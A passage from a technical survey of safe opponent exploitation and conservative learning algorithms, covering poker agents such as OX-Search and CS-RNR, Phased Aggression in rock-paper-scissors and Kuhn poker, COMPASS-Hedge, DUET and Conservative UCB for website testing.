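The same constraints can help a program exploit its opponent. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a standard called adaptation safety, which requires a strategy adapted to an opponent to be no more exploitable than the default. They argue that nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy for a large game, so even a program that never adapts accepts some worst-case loss. If an adapted strategy has a worst case at least as good as the default's, forbidding it gives up winnings without reducing the greatest possible loss.

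In one example, a rock-paper-scissors player chooses paper half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each by default. This loses an average of a quarter of a unit per game to an opponent who always plays scissors. If the player swaps the frequencies of rock and paper, it wins an average of a quarter against the same opponent. Both strategies have an exploitability of a quarter, so the change is adaptation safe.

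In terms of the basic rule, the benchmark is the default's guarantee, as it is for Jeary and Turrini, and the worst-case loss against it is zero, so the departure needs no budget. But the agent can never accept a lower guarantee than the default's, however much the opponent has given away, so a near-perfect default leaves it almost no room to adapt. The argument also leaves out how likely each worst case is. An ordinary opponent may never find the flaw in the default, but one who fakes a habit to provoke a particular response knows where that response is weak. Departing may therefore make the worst-case loss more likely, even though it doesn't make it larger.

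Ge and colleagues' program, OX-Search, calculates the most the opponent could win against the default with each hand they might hold at the start of a subgame. The new strategy must not let the opponent win more than that with any of those hands. These are the constraints of safe subgame solving without the slack from gifts. Among the strategies that satisfy them, OX-Search picks the one that reduces the opponent's winnings most, giving more weight to the hands the opponent probably holds. It assumes perfect play from then on, so it cannot plan to exploit the opponent's later mistakes.

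OX-Search remained less exploitable than its default in both Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, and a much larger game, however inaccurate the opponent model was. An earlier method, Safe Exploitation Search, has a setting that adjusts it between safe play and exploitation. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* gives an upper bound on the method's exploitability, but Ge and colleagues point out that the resulting strategy may still be less safe than the default. They found that Safe Exploitation Search lowered exploitability in the larger game but was less effective in Leduc.

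### From a suspected habit to a checked strategy

Li and Huang's method, CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), allows each strategy a small loss. They tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards, two rounds of betting and 288 decision situations, which is small enough for a computer to find a strategy's exact worst case. The agent starts with a close approximation to an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at six checkpoints in an 800-hand match.

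At each checkpoint, the agent first looks for habits in the opponent's play. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise, and records how often the opponent takes each action. If it never saw the cards, it spreads the decision over the hands the opponent could have held. It then calculates a confidence sequence for each frequency, a range that contains the true frequency throughout the match with a stated probability, so the agent can check it repeatedly without accumulating false alarms. The agent confirms a habit only if the whole range is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. For an opponent with a fixed strategy, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5% under Li and Huang's assumptions about the sampling.

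Next, the agent builds a cautious model of the opponent. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 10% of the time in some group, and the range for this opponent is 25% to 41%. The model adds 15 percentage points to the equilibrium frequency, the smallest difference consistent with the range. Where the agent has not confirmed a habit, the model uses the equilibrium frequency.

The agent then calculates a restricted response to this model. Like the method in *Safe Equilibrium*, this calculation assumes that the opponent only partly follows the model, here with weight $p$ at every decision. A weight of 0 gives equilibrium play, and a weight of 1 gives the full best reply to the model. Against one opponent who called far too often, an intermediate weight of 0.5 with a perfect model captured 46% of the best reply's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

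Finally, the agent works through the whole game to find the opponent's best reply to the complete new strategy, which gives the strategy's exploitability. If the exploitability is at most 0.15 chips a hand, the agent may play the strategy, without altering it afterwards. Otherwise it discards the strategy and falls back to a lower weight. In Leduc, calculating a response took 6.62 seconds and checking it took about 3 milliseconds.

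The guarantee follows from the definition of exploitability. No opponent can push the agent's average more than 0.15 chips a hand below the value of the game, apart from a small error in calculating that value. The check doesn't use the opponent model, so the guarantee holds if the model is wrong. The guarantees of McCracken and Bowling and of Ganzfried and Sandholm also hold in that case, although Li and Huang write that earlier guarantees degrade. CS-RNR is more distinctive for its cautious way of finding strategies that earn a good return for a small risk.

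### Results in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang programmed 24 opponents for their main experiment. Half made one or two glaring errors, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. Each method played ten matches of 800 hands against each opponent. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain (chips a hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
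|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the opponent's actual strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, weight fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

CS-RNR earned 6.2 times as much as the binary gate, which tries out a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands and switches to the full best reply only if its winnings confirm the weakness. The gate is a weak baseline, however. It often never reached a decision, and losses from its trials made it lose to three opponents. A restricted response with a fixed weight of 0.5 earned nearly as much as CS-RNR and also stayed within the limit. Checking removes the need to know a suitable weight in advance. In a smaller test, a fixed weight of 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248.

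The simple mixture used the same opponent model as CS-RNR but played the full best reply in half of its hands and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. It exceeded the limit by a factor of 13.6. Against a model close to equilibrium, many actions earn almost the same, and computing a best reply does not take into account how risky each one is. The resulting strategy is extreme, and playing it half the time only halves its exploitability.

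Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands across Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice, using opponents designed to cause trouble. The agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated exploitability by more than the 0.005-chip tolerance. This follows from the definition if the program works correctly, so the audit mainly tests the calculations. Comparing the agent with and without the limit is more informative. Against an opponent that faked a weakness and then played the best reply to the agent's response, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

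CS-RNR's main weakness is that it needs a lot of evidence. An opponent who takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% is hard to distinguish from an equilibrium player with fewer than about 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations in each group. Against 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations, the agent, using a version of the detector suited to long matches, found something to exploit in only 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

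CS-RNR can also miss larger errors if they are rare. In the bigger version of Leduc, three opponents blundered only in a rare situation. A perfectly informed player could have won at least 1.30 chips a hand from each of them, but CS-RNR won nothing from them in 800 hands because it had too few examples.

### Limits that reset and budgets that do not

CS-RNR's limit of 0.15 chips a hand permits an expected loss of 750 chips over 5,000 hands, whereas a budget funded by surplus never permits a loss greater than the initial stake. The fixed limit can also be too strict, since an agent that is 100 chips ahead because of its opponent's mistakes still cannot play a strategy with an exploitability of 0.20 chips a hand.

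A budget for the whole match need not come from surplus. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, give their agent a fixed amount of deviation from its default for each session. They measure deviation by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Every decision that departs from the default uses up some of the budget $B$, and nothing refills it. If the session's result must lie between $-U$ and $U$, the agent's expected result differs from the default's by at most

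$$U\sqrt{2B}.$$

This bound is weak in terms of chips. A player can lose 13 chips in a hand of Leduc, so $U$ is 13,000 for a session of 1,000 hands, and even a budget of 0.02 permits a difference of 2,600 chips. The formula also limits the agent's gains, because it never gives the agent more freedom after a success.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, increasing the budget from very small to large raised the agent's gain over its default against weak opponents from 0.0258 to 0.0754, and its loss against the worst opponent from 0.0047 to 0.0196. Without a budget limit, the gain was 0.1037 and the loss 0.0915. Because the budget never refills, they also trained the agent to estimate what the remainder might be worth later. In a test with the best opportunities near the end, it still had enough budget for 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future.

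Hu and colleagues' full agent did better than OX-Search against both weak and strong opponents, but neither program met Ge and colleagues' standard in this comparison because both were more exploitable than the default. The default had an exploitability of 0.0163, Hu and colleagues' agent 0.0264, and OX-Search 0.0414. Ge and colleagues' theorem rules out such an increase for OX-Search, so the version tested here probably relaxed its constraints or satisfied them only approximately.

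To combine CS-RNR with an earned budget, an agent would replace the constant 0.15 with its current surplus plus any stake. The check already gives the worst-case loss, but the agent would still need a safe way to credit itself for the opponent's mistakes after each hand. Jeary and Turrini's EEFEWP algorithm does this when both players show their cards, but it never plays anything between its default and a full best reply. CS-RNR's intermediate responses could let an agent start departing from its default with a much smaller surplus.

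The combined agent would have to compare its strategy's exploitability with its budget before every hand, since CS-RNR can play the same strategy for 160 hands between checkpoints. Small errors would also matter more, because an error of 0.005 chips a hand barely changes a fixed limit but could add 25 chips of false surplus over 5,000 hands. Using the default's own guarantee as the benchmark would avoid errors from estimating the value of the game, because the full check calculates that guarantee exactly.

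In full-size poker, however, a complete check is impractical. An approximate search may miss the opponent's best reply and make a strategy look safer than it is, so the agent would need a proven upper bound on exploitability, which Li and Huang leave for future work. They also suggest returning to a safer strategy when actual winnings are lower than expected. That would be harmless because it only makes the agent more cautious, but raising the exploitability limit after good results would repeat the mistake of risking winnings that came from luck.

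### What players learn from the cards on the table

Detecting an opponent's habits and crediting their mistakes both depend on seeing their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, from August 2026, explains why shown hands can mislead. Suppose an opponent who faces a final bet either calls and shows their cards or folds and hides them. The opponent called in every hand shown, so an estimate from these hands alone puts the folding rate at zero, whatever the true rate. More data only narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer.

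The remedy is to compare the hands shown with all the hands dealt. If the opponent faces the bet 1,000 times, holds a strong hand half the time, and calls and shows a strong hand 400 times, it must have folded about 100 strong hands. This works only if the agent sees every strong hand that the opponent didn't fold. In longer hands, the agent may have to check and call until the cards are shown. The agent departs from the default in these probes to gain information, and the method allows only strategies whose worst case stays within a fixed distance of the default's guarantee.

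The restriction determines how often a probe can reach the situation of interest, a quantity the paper calls safe observation capacity. Halving this capacity doubles the number of hands needed to estimate the opponent's behaviour, and halving the margin of error quadruples it. If the default never reaches the situation, the capacity is proportional to the permitted loss when that loss is small, so halving the loss also doubles the number of hands.

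In a simulated endgame with a million hands, one opponent folded too often, and probing raised the gain that the agent could guarantee against it from 0.485 to 0.692 chips a hand. Another opponent changed which hands it folded but not how often it folded overall, so its public actions did not reveal the change. Probing detected the change in all 30 simulations, with no false alarms in 30 control runs. These estimates assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed, but the limit on losses does not depend on that assumption.

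The losses could be large in a real match. Libratus, the program that used Brown and Sandholm's techniques to defeat four leading professionals in 2017, played only 120,000 hands against them. The endgame experiment permitted a loss of half a chip per hand, or 500,000 chips over a million hands. An earned budget would cap that loss, and probes could add to the budget by revealing mistakes that the agent could not otherwise count. But the agent would need a stake, or some surplus from mistakes it had already seen, to cover the first probe that risked a loss.

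## Phased Aggression: turning a one-unit stake into large gains

Ganzfried and Sandholm proved that their agents are safe but, as Müller and colleagues point out, not that the agents win anything by departing from the default. An agent with a bad opponent model could use up all its gifts on the wrong strategy. By contrast, a standard learning algorithm has low regret to the best fixed strategy, so its winnings against a weak opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. But while it learns, it may lose an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ to a strong opponent. Müller and colleagues ask whether an agent can lose at most a constant amount to any opponent, however long the match, and still win an amount proportional to $T$ against a weak one.

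It can, under conditions that depend on how much the agent sees after each round.

### An agent that sees every result

Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, solved the problem for an agent that learns what every option would have earned. A rock-paper-scissors player, for example, learns this from the opponent's move. Each option earns between 0 and 1 a round, and the default can be any fixed mixture of the options.

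The paper begins with a simple sequence on which standard learners earn less than the default, an equal mixture of two options. The first option earns 1 in odd rounds and nothing in even rounds, and the second does the reverse, so the default earns exactly 1 in every pair of rounds. A standard learner shifts a little weight, on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$, towards the option that just earned 1, and then the other option earns 1. The learner loses that small amount in every pair of rounds, so after $T$ rounds it is behind the default by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, even though neither option was better.

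Their algorithm, Phased Aggression, combines the default with a standard learner. It requires a learner that never falls more than a known amount $R$ behind the best option, where $R$ typically grows like $\sqrt{T}$. In phase $k$, the agent gives the learner's strategy a weight of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{2^{k-1}}{R}$$

and the default the remaining weight. The phase ends when the best option has earned $2R$ more than the default since the phase began. The agent then doubles the learner's weight and restarts the learner from scratch. Once the weight reaches 1, the agent stops using the default.

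The proof relies on the learner never being more than $R$ behind the best option. The default is a mixture of the options, so it cannot earn more than the best one, and the learner is never more than $R$ behind the default either. The agent puts a weight of $2^{k-1}/R$ on the learner in phase $k$, so it can lose at most $2^{k-1}$ to the default during that phase. If the phase ends, the best option is $2R$ ahead of the default, so the learner is at least $R$ ahead. The agent has then gained at least $2^{k-1}$ relative to the default.

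| Phase | Weight on the learner | Guaranteed budget at the start | Largest possible loss | Smallest gain if the phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/R$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $2/R$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | $4/R$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | $8/R$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the game stops during phase $k$, the agent's total loss to the default is at most

$$2^{k-1} - \left(1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-2}\right) = 1.$$

Phased Aggression applies the basic budget rule to phases instead of rounds. The agent starts with a stake of one unit, and in each phase it risks that stake plus the surplus it is certain to have earned in earlier phases.

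Judging a whole phase at once lets the agent depart much more often. If $R$ is 74 and the match lasts 10,000 rounds, an agent departing with a weight of $1/74$ could lose $1/74$ of a unit every round, or about 135 units in total. The learner's guarantee limits the total loss to one unit, because a learner moves away from options that keep losing.

Staying safe makes the agent learn more slowly. It can fall up to $2R$ behind the best option in each phase, so its regret to the best option can reach $2R(\log_2 R + 1)$, compared with $R$ for the learner alone. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that some extra regret is unavoidable. Any algorithm whose regret to the best option is of order $\sqrt{T}$ must, on some sequence, also have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ to the default. Even an algorithm that allows regret of up to $\sqrt{T \log T}/10$ to the best option cannot guarantee constant regret to the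 default.

They also found a way to manage without restarts. Their second algorithm, D-Prod, treats the default as an extra option with nearly all the initial weight. Every other option has a small account, and in each round the algorithm multiplies it by

$$1 + \eta\,(\text{the option's gain} - \text{the default's gain}),$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. This is like staking a fixed fraction of the account on the option beating the default. With three options and 10,000 rounds, the accounts start with about 1% of the total weight between them. That is all they can lose, which limits the agent's loss to roughly one unit, whereas the account of an option that keeps winning grows exponentially.

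An agent doesn't need a stake if it only has to match the worst of $N$ options. Even-Dar and colleagues have it play an equal mixture of the options until the best is $NR$ ahead of the worst. The mixture is then at least $R$ ahead of the worst, which covers everything the agent could lose.

### An agent that sees only its own result

Under bandit feedback, the agent cannot run the test that ends a phase, because the test needs every option's result. Lattimore (2015) proved in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that bandit feedback can make the goal impossible. If an agent with $K$ actions keeps its regret against one of them to at most $B$ over $T$ rounds, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least proportional to $TK/B$. When $B$ is a constant, that regret can grow in proportion to $T$, as it could if the agent never learned.

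For example, suppose the default arm gives a reward of 0.5 every round, and a second arm gives 1 with a probability of either 45% or 55%. If the probability is 45%, the agent loses 0.05 per try on average compared with the default, so an agent with a loss limit of one unit can make 20 tries. In 20 tries, a 45% arm gives a reward 9 times on average and a 55% arm 11 times, but either count typically varies by about two, so the agent cannot tell which arm it has. If it continues and the arm is bad, it will exceed its limit. If it stops and the arm is good, it gives up 0.05 a round, or about 500 units over 10,000 rounds.

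Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". With two arms and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constant factors, an agent can have a regret of 100 to each arm, or 10 to one and 1,000 to the other. Lattimore also gives an algorithm that achieves these combinations up to a constant factor when each arm's average payoff is fixed. A company with a single existing web page faces this trade-off, and conservative bandit algorithms avoid it by letting the permitted loss grow as a percentage of revenue.

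### A default that tries every action

Lattimore's result applies to a default that always takes the same action. Müller and colleagues noticed that a mixed default is different, because an agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability learns about all three without departing from its default. Their version of Phased Aggression requires the default to choose every action with probability at least $\delta > 0$.

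The algorithm works with costs between 0 and 1 rather than gains. After each round, the agent divides the cost it observed by the probability of the action it took, and enters zero for every other action. If scissors costs 1 and the agent plays it a third of the time, the agent enters a cost of 3 in a third of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true cost of 1. The learner favours actions with a low total estimated cost, giving each a probability proportional to $e^{-\eta \times \text{total}}$. The agent ends a phase when, on these estimates, the best action is more than $2R$ ahead of the default, with

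$$R = \frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{2T \ln A}$$

for a game with $A$ actions. While the default has at least half the weight, every action has a probability of at least $\delta/2$, so no single estimate can exceed $2/\delta$. This bound is what limits the learner's estimated regret to $R$. The gains of 1, 2, 4 and so on then follow as before.

Müller and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the agent's expected regret to the default is at most 1 and its expected regret to the best fixed strategy is at most of order $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium strategy uses every action, the agent's expected total is at most 1 below $T$ times the value of the game.

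The agent uses the same noisy estimates to score both itself and the default, so a round of pure default play leaves the balance unchanged whatever happens. The noise therefore does not make the method unsafe in the way that "risk what you've won" was. Until the learner takes over completely, the estimated loss relative to the default stays within one unit on every run. Because the estimates are correct on average, the expected loss also stays within one unit. For the final phase, Müller and colleagues bound the expected loss directly.

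The factor $1/\delta$ can make $R$ very large. If the default plays one of two actions only 1% of the time and the match lasts 10,000 rounds, $R$ is about 11,800. That is more than the agent could possibly lose, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee of how well it will learn. Müller and colleagues prove that any algorithm with constant regret to such a default must have worst-case regret of order at least $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ to the best strategy. In this example, their algorithm's guarantee has a factor of 100 where the lower bound has 10. They close most of the gap with a separate algorithm for losses with fixed averages, but not for losses that an opponent can choose.

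If the default never plays some actions, the agent can ignore them and run the algorithm on the others. Its losses are still limited to a constant, but it can't exploit an opponent's weaknesses when doing so requires the ignored actions.

### Ten thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, $\delta$ is 1/3. For 10,000 rounds, $R$ is about 445, so the agent starts by following the learner in about one round out of 445, a weight of about 0.002. The weight reaches 1 after nine doublings, so there are at most ten phases. Payoffs in the usual scoring range from −1 to 1, twice the width of the cost scale, so a limit of one unit of cost equals two units of payoff. Müller and colleagues write that rescaling leaves the bound unchanged, but this is true only in cost units. An agent that wants to risk only one unit of payoff can halve the first weight.

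Suppose the opponent always plays rock. On the cost scale, paper has a cost of 0 and random play has an average cost of 1/2, so the gap grows by half a unit a round and takes about 1,780 rounds to reach $2R$. The agent completes five phases by about round 8,900. The match ends during the sixth phase, with the agent still giving the learner only 7% of the weight. With the published learning rate, the agent wins roughly 100 units in the usual scoring, while a player who always chose paper would win 10,000.

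Gains proportional to $T$ therefore appear only in long matches. Over 100,000 rounds, the agent finishes all the mixed phases after about 62,000 rounds and wins roughly 40,000 units. Over a million rounds, it wins nearly 80% of the maximum.

Most of the delay comes from bandit feedback, which a rock-paper-scissors player can avoid by using the opponent's moves to calculate what every action would have earned. With that information, a standard learner has an $R$ of about 74 for 10,000 rounds, and Phased Aggression needs only seven mixed phases of about 300 rounds each. The learner takes over after about 2,100 rounds, and the agent wins roughly 8,000 units. Müller and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that applied the full-information algorithms to safe play in zero-sum games, although the step is straightforward.

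Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, so an agent with no stake could never give the learner any weight. With a stake, each completed phase at least doubles the guaranteed budget, and the size of the stake affects only how many doublings the agent needs. Cutting the stake from one unit to an eighth of a unit would add three phases.

### Results in Kuhn poker

Müller and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm for games with several decisions and hidden cards. They used a symmetrical form of Kuhn poker, so the value of the game was zero. They barred the agent from actions that the equilibrium strategy never takes, such as opening with a bet when holding a queen. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and they averaged the expected winnings over five runs. The table describes their graphs.

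| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy | Standard learner | Phased Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets a jack | Wins nothing | Loses at first, then wins steadily | Wins nothing at first, then wins as fast as the learner |
| Bets and calls only with a king or queen | Wins less than it could | Loses at first, then wins faster | Matches the equilibrium strategy, then wins as fast as the learner |
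| Bets and calls only with a king | Wins nothing | Wins from the start | Wins at a similar rate after a delay |
| Plays at random in 5% of hands | Wins a little | Loses throughout | Wins slightly more than the equilibrium strategy |
| Plays at random in 20% of hands | Wins | Loses at first, then gains at a similar rate | Wins slightly more than the equilibrium strategy |
| Plays at random in 50% of hands | Wins | Overtakes Phased Aggression | Wins slightly more than the equilibrium strategy |

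Always betting a jack, like never bluffing, is an error but not a gift, so Ganzfried and Sandholm's agents could never begin to exploit it, but the agent with a stake could. When an opponent played at random half the time, the standard learner did better because it could use the actions that Phased Aggression had ruled out.

Phased Aggression also won money from the standard learner and did not lose to the equilibrium strategy. But these tests probably used less cautious settings than the proof requires. The formula for $R$ in games of this kind gives more than 1,500 for 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker, even with a low count of the decisions involved. An agent with that $R$ would need a gap of more than 3,000 units to finish its first phase, so it would hardly depart from its default during the match. The tests suggest the method works in practice with a smaller $R$, but the theorem does not cover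 such an agent.

### Luck and opponents who adapt

The one-unit limit applies to expected losses. In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, luck alone typically leaves a random player about 80 units ahead or behind, so nobody could check the limit from the result of one match.

The limit on losses holds against every opponent, including one who knows the algorithm and reacts to it. Müller and colleagues prove large gains only against opponents whose strategies may change over time but do not depend on what the agent does. An opponent who adapts could play rock while the agent plays at random, then switch to an equal mixture once the agent starts to favour paper. The agent would still do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy against the opponent's actual moves, but even that strategy might win little. Müller and colleagues leave open how much an agent is guaranteed to win against a weak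 opponent who adapts.

### When the length of the game is unknown

Phased Aggression requires $T$ in advance to set $R$. Its threshold of $2R$ also stays high when one option is obviously better and a learner would need far less room for error. COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm from *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, March 2026), addresses both problems for agents that see every result. The agent starts with a low estimate of the learner's regret and raises it only when the actual regret exceeds it. Each time, the agent at least doubles the estimate and starts a new stage with a small weight on the learner. Within a stage, the weight increases in phases as before.

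The agent can stop at any time, and it doesn't need to know whether it faces an opponent or a stable environment. Its regret relative to the best option is of order $\sqrt{T}$ against an opponent, up to logarithmic factors. If the payoffs have fixed averages and the best option leads by a margin $\Delta$, the regret falls to order $(\log T)^2/\Delta$. The guarantee against opponents assumes that their reactions to the history of play are limited in total size, which excludes an opponent who responds sharply to everything the agent does. The limit on losses relative to the default does not depend on this assumption.

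In exchange, the agent gives up the constant limit on its loss to the default. Every new stage needs a new stake, and a completed phase may gain up to two units less than it put at risk, so the total permitted loss grows like $(\log T)^2$. This is much slower than $\sqrt{T}$ in very long games, but at 10,000 rounds $(\log T)^2$ is about 85 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, ignoring constant factors. An agent that knows a match will last about this long is better off with the original algorithm, which limits the loss to one unit.

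In an experiment on daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to both NVIDIA, the best single share in hindsight, and SPY, a fund that tracks the index. Two versions of a standard learner fell well behind both. Staying close to both is less impressive than it sounds, because the difference between an algorithm's regret to NVIDIA and its regret to SPY depends only on the two benchmarks. An algorithm can be close to both only if the benchmarks are close to each other, so converting returns into bounded losses must have removed most of NVIDIA's lead. The experiment does still show that COMPASS-Hedge performed much better than the standard learners.

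In the other experiment, an opponent in a zero-sum game switched between strategies designed to mislead standard learners. COMPASS-Hedge's average regret shrank towards zero whether its default was good or bad, and with a good default COMPASS-Hedge sometimes did better than the standard learner. An agent that always followed a bad default kept losing at a steady rate.

### Choices made of several parts

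*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended the method to agents that choose a combination of parts and see the loss from each part they chose. For example, a delivery company picks a route and learns the delay on each road along it. There may be too many routes for a default to try them all, but the paper's algorithm, DUET, only needs a default that uses every road with at least some probability $\delta$, even if it never takes the best route.

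DUET also works in stages and phases, but it demands more surplus before it raises the learner's weight. Let $L$ be the largest possible cost of one round. On the estimated costs, the completed phases of a stage have gained more than $3L$, $6L$, $12L$ and so on, while the phase in progress can lose at most $2L$, $4L$, $8L$ and so on. A stage that ends in phase $k$ therefore loses at most

$$2 \cdot 2^{k-1}L - 3\left(2^{k-1} - 1\right)L = \left(3 - 2^{k-1}\right)L,$$

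which is never more than $2L$. From the third phase onwards it is negative, so the stage as a whole is certain to finish ahead of the default on the estimates.

The number of stages grows with the logarithm of $T$, and so does the limit on the expected loss to the default. Suppose each route has at most ten roads, each road costs at most 1, and the default uses every road at least 10% of the time. The company's expected loss to its default is then at most 420 units over 10,000 rounds, equal to the cost of 42 worst-case trips, and at most 560 units over a million rounds.

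The condition on the default is hard to relax. Hu and colleagues use an argument like Lattimore's to show that, if the default never tries some part, an agent with logarithmic regret relative to the default may have regret of order $T/\log T$ relative to the best choice.

DUET's learning guarantee is weaker in practice. Its regret against the best route is of order $\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithmic factors, but in the delivery example those factors multiply the bound by $21^3$, or 9,261. Unless the unspecified constant in the proof is tiny, the bound for 10,000 rounds is larger than the most the company could lose. The algorithm also must list every possible route during its mixed phases, which is infeasible for a large road network. The support for DUET comes from its proofs, and how quickly it would improve on a real default has yet to be tested.

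## Conservative UCB: experimenting on a website without losing more than a tenth of revenue

A company that tests new pages on its website faces the trade-off that Lattimore described. Wu and colleagues ease this trade-off by letting the permitted loss grow with revenue. Their fictional company, Zonlex, can afford to lose a tenth of what its old page would have earned. It must stay within this limit at all times, not just at the end of the year, because it needs the cash for daily operations.

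Internet companies usually run A/B tests, which show a new page to a small share of visitors for a fixed period. If two pages are almost equally good, the test takes a very long time to find the better one, and a company that stops early may choose the worse one. An ordinary bandit algorithm keeps adjusting which page it shows, but it starts by trying every page and may lose too much revenue.

### The limit and the budget

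Treat each visitor as a round. Page 0 is the default, pages 1 to $K$ are the alternatives, and $\mu_i$ is the average reward from page $i$, between 0 and 1. If $I_s$ is the page shown in round $s$ and $\alpha$ is the allowance, the company requires after every round $t$ that

$$\mu_{I_1} + \mu_{I_2} + \dots + \mu_{I_t} \ge t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0.$$

The budget $Z_t$ is the left side minus the right side. A default round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and a round with page $i$ changes it by $\mu_i - (1-\alpha)\mu_0$. If the default page averages 0.5 and the allowance is 10%, each default round adds 0.05. A new page reduces the budget only if it averages less than 0.45, so a page can be slightly worse than the default without reducing it.

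The limit applies to average rewards, so a run of bad luck can still take actual revenue below 90%. The company knows $\mu_0$ from long experience, but it doesn't know the other averages, so it has to estimate its budget cautiously.

### Saving first

Wu and colleagues begin with a simple algorithm, BudgetFirst. It shows only the default page until the company has saved enough to cover any later losses, then switches permanently to an ordinary learning algorithm. If the learner never falls more than $R$ behind the best page, it never falls more than $R$ behind the default either, so the company has to save $R$. At $\alpha\mu_0$ a round, this takes $R/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds.

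In the example, the company needs 20 default rounds for every unit of $R$. If $R$ is 300, it shows the old page 6,000 times before its first experiment. If the best page averages 0.6, the company forgoes 0.1 a round while it waits, or 600 units in total, twice the loss that the savings are meant to cover. If the best page averaged 1, the company would forgo 3,000.

Over $T$ rounds, $R$ is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The regret of BudgetFirst can therefore reach the order of

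$$\frac{1}{\alpha\mu_0}\sqrt{KT}.$$

Saving first multiplies the cost of learning by up to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, because the company must save enough in advance to cover the learner's largest possible loss, which grows with the length of the experiment.

### Alternating between saving and trying

Conservative UCB starts experimenting as soon as its budget covers a single trial and returns to the default whenever the budget runs low. It builds on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm. UCB calculates a range for each page's average and shows the page whose range has the highest upper end. A page with few trials has a wide range, so UCB tries it. As results come in, the range narrows, and UCB drops the page if it is poor.

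In each round, Conservative UCB takes four steps:

1. It calculates a range for the average reward of every alternative page. The lower end is never below 0, the smallest average a page can have.
2. It picks the page with the highest upper end as the candidate.
3. It estimates what the budget would be after showing the candidate. It counts every past default round at $\mu_0$, and every past trial, as well as the candidate, at the lower end of that page's range.
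4. If the estimate is zero or more, it shows the candidate. Otherwise it shows the default page.

If $N_i$ is the number of times the company has shown page $i$, $\lambda_i$ the lower end of its range and $J$ the candidate, the estimate in round $t$ is

$$N_0\mu_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} N_i\lambda_i + \lambda_J - (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t.$$

As long as every range contains the true average, this estimate never exceeds the real budget, and the induction for the basic rule applies. Wu and colleagues make the ranges wide enough that all of them are correct in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. The company chooses $\delta$.

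In the example, an untried page counts as 0, so a trial takes 0.45 from the budget. Nine default rounds save exactly that amount, so the first trial comes in round 10. The company learns very little about a page's average from one trial, so the lower end of the page's range stays at 0. The company then needs nine more default rounds before each new trial, so the next trials come in rounds 20 and 30.

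This continues until some page has enough results to raise the lower end of its confidence interval above 0. The algorithm then recalculates the value of all that page's earlier trials, which restores part of the budget they used. Once the lower end passes 0.45, the company can show the page without using any budget. After enough trials of a good page, the company never has to return to the default.

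### Why alternating only adds to the cost

Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KT\ell} + \frac{K\ell}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $\ell$ grows roughly like the logarithm of $T$. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint.

The proof bounds how much budget each alternative page can use. If a page's average is $\Delta$ below that of the best page, UCB drops it after about $4\ell/\Delta^2$ trials. By then it has used at most about $6\ell/\Delta$ of the budget, including the allowance for uncertainty. A good page also uses budget at first because the algorithm underestimates its average, but this amount shrinks as evidence accumulates. The total for all pages therefore grows only logarithmically with $T$, and so does the number of default rounds needed to cover it.

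The difference is large in long experiments. With four alternative pages, a million rounds and a failure probability of one in a million, Conservative UCB's first term is about 9,700 and its second, which comes from the constraint, is about 1,900, ignoring constant factors. BudgetFirst would multiply a term of about 8,100 by 20. In a run of 10,000 rounds, however, Conservative UCB's constraint term is the larger of the two, at about 1,450 compared with 850.

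No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that keeps to the limit must, for some set of pages, have an expected regret of at least about

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\}.$$

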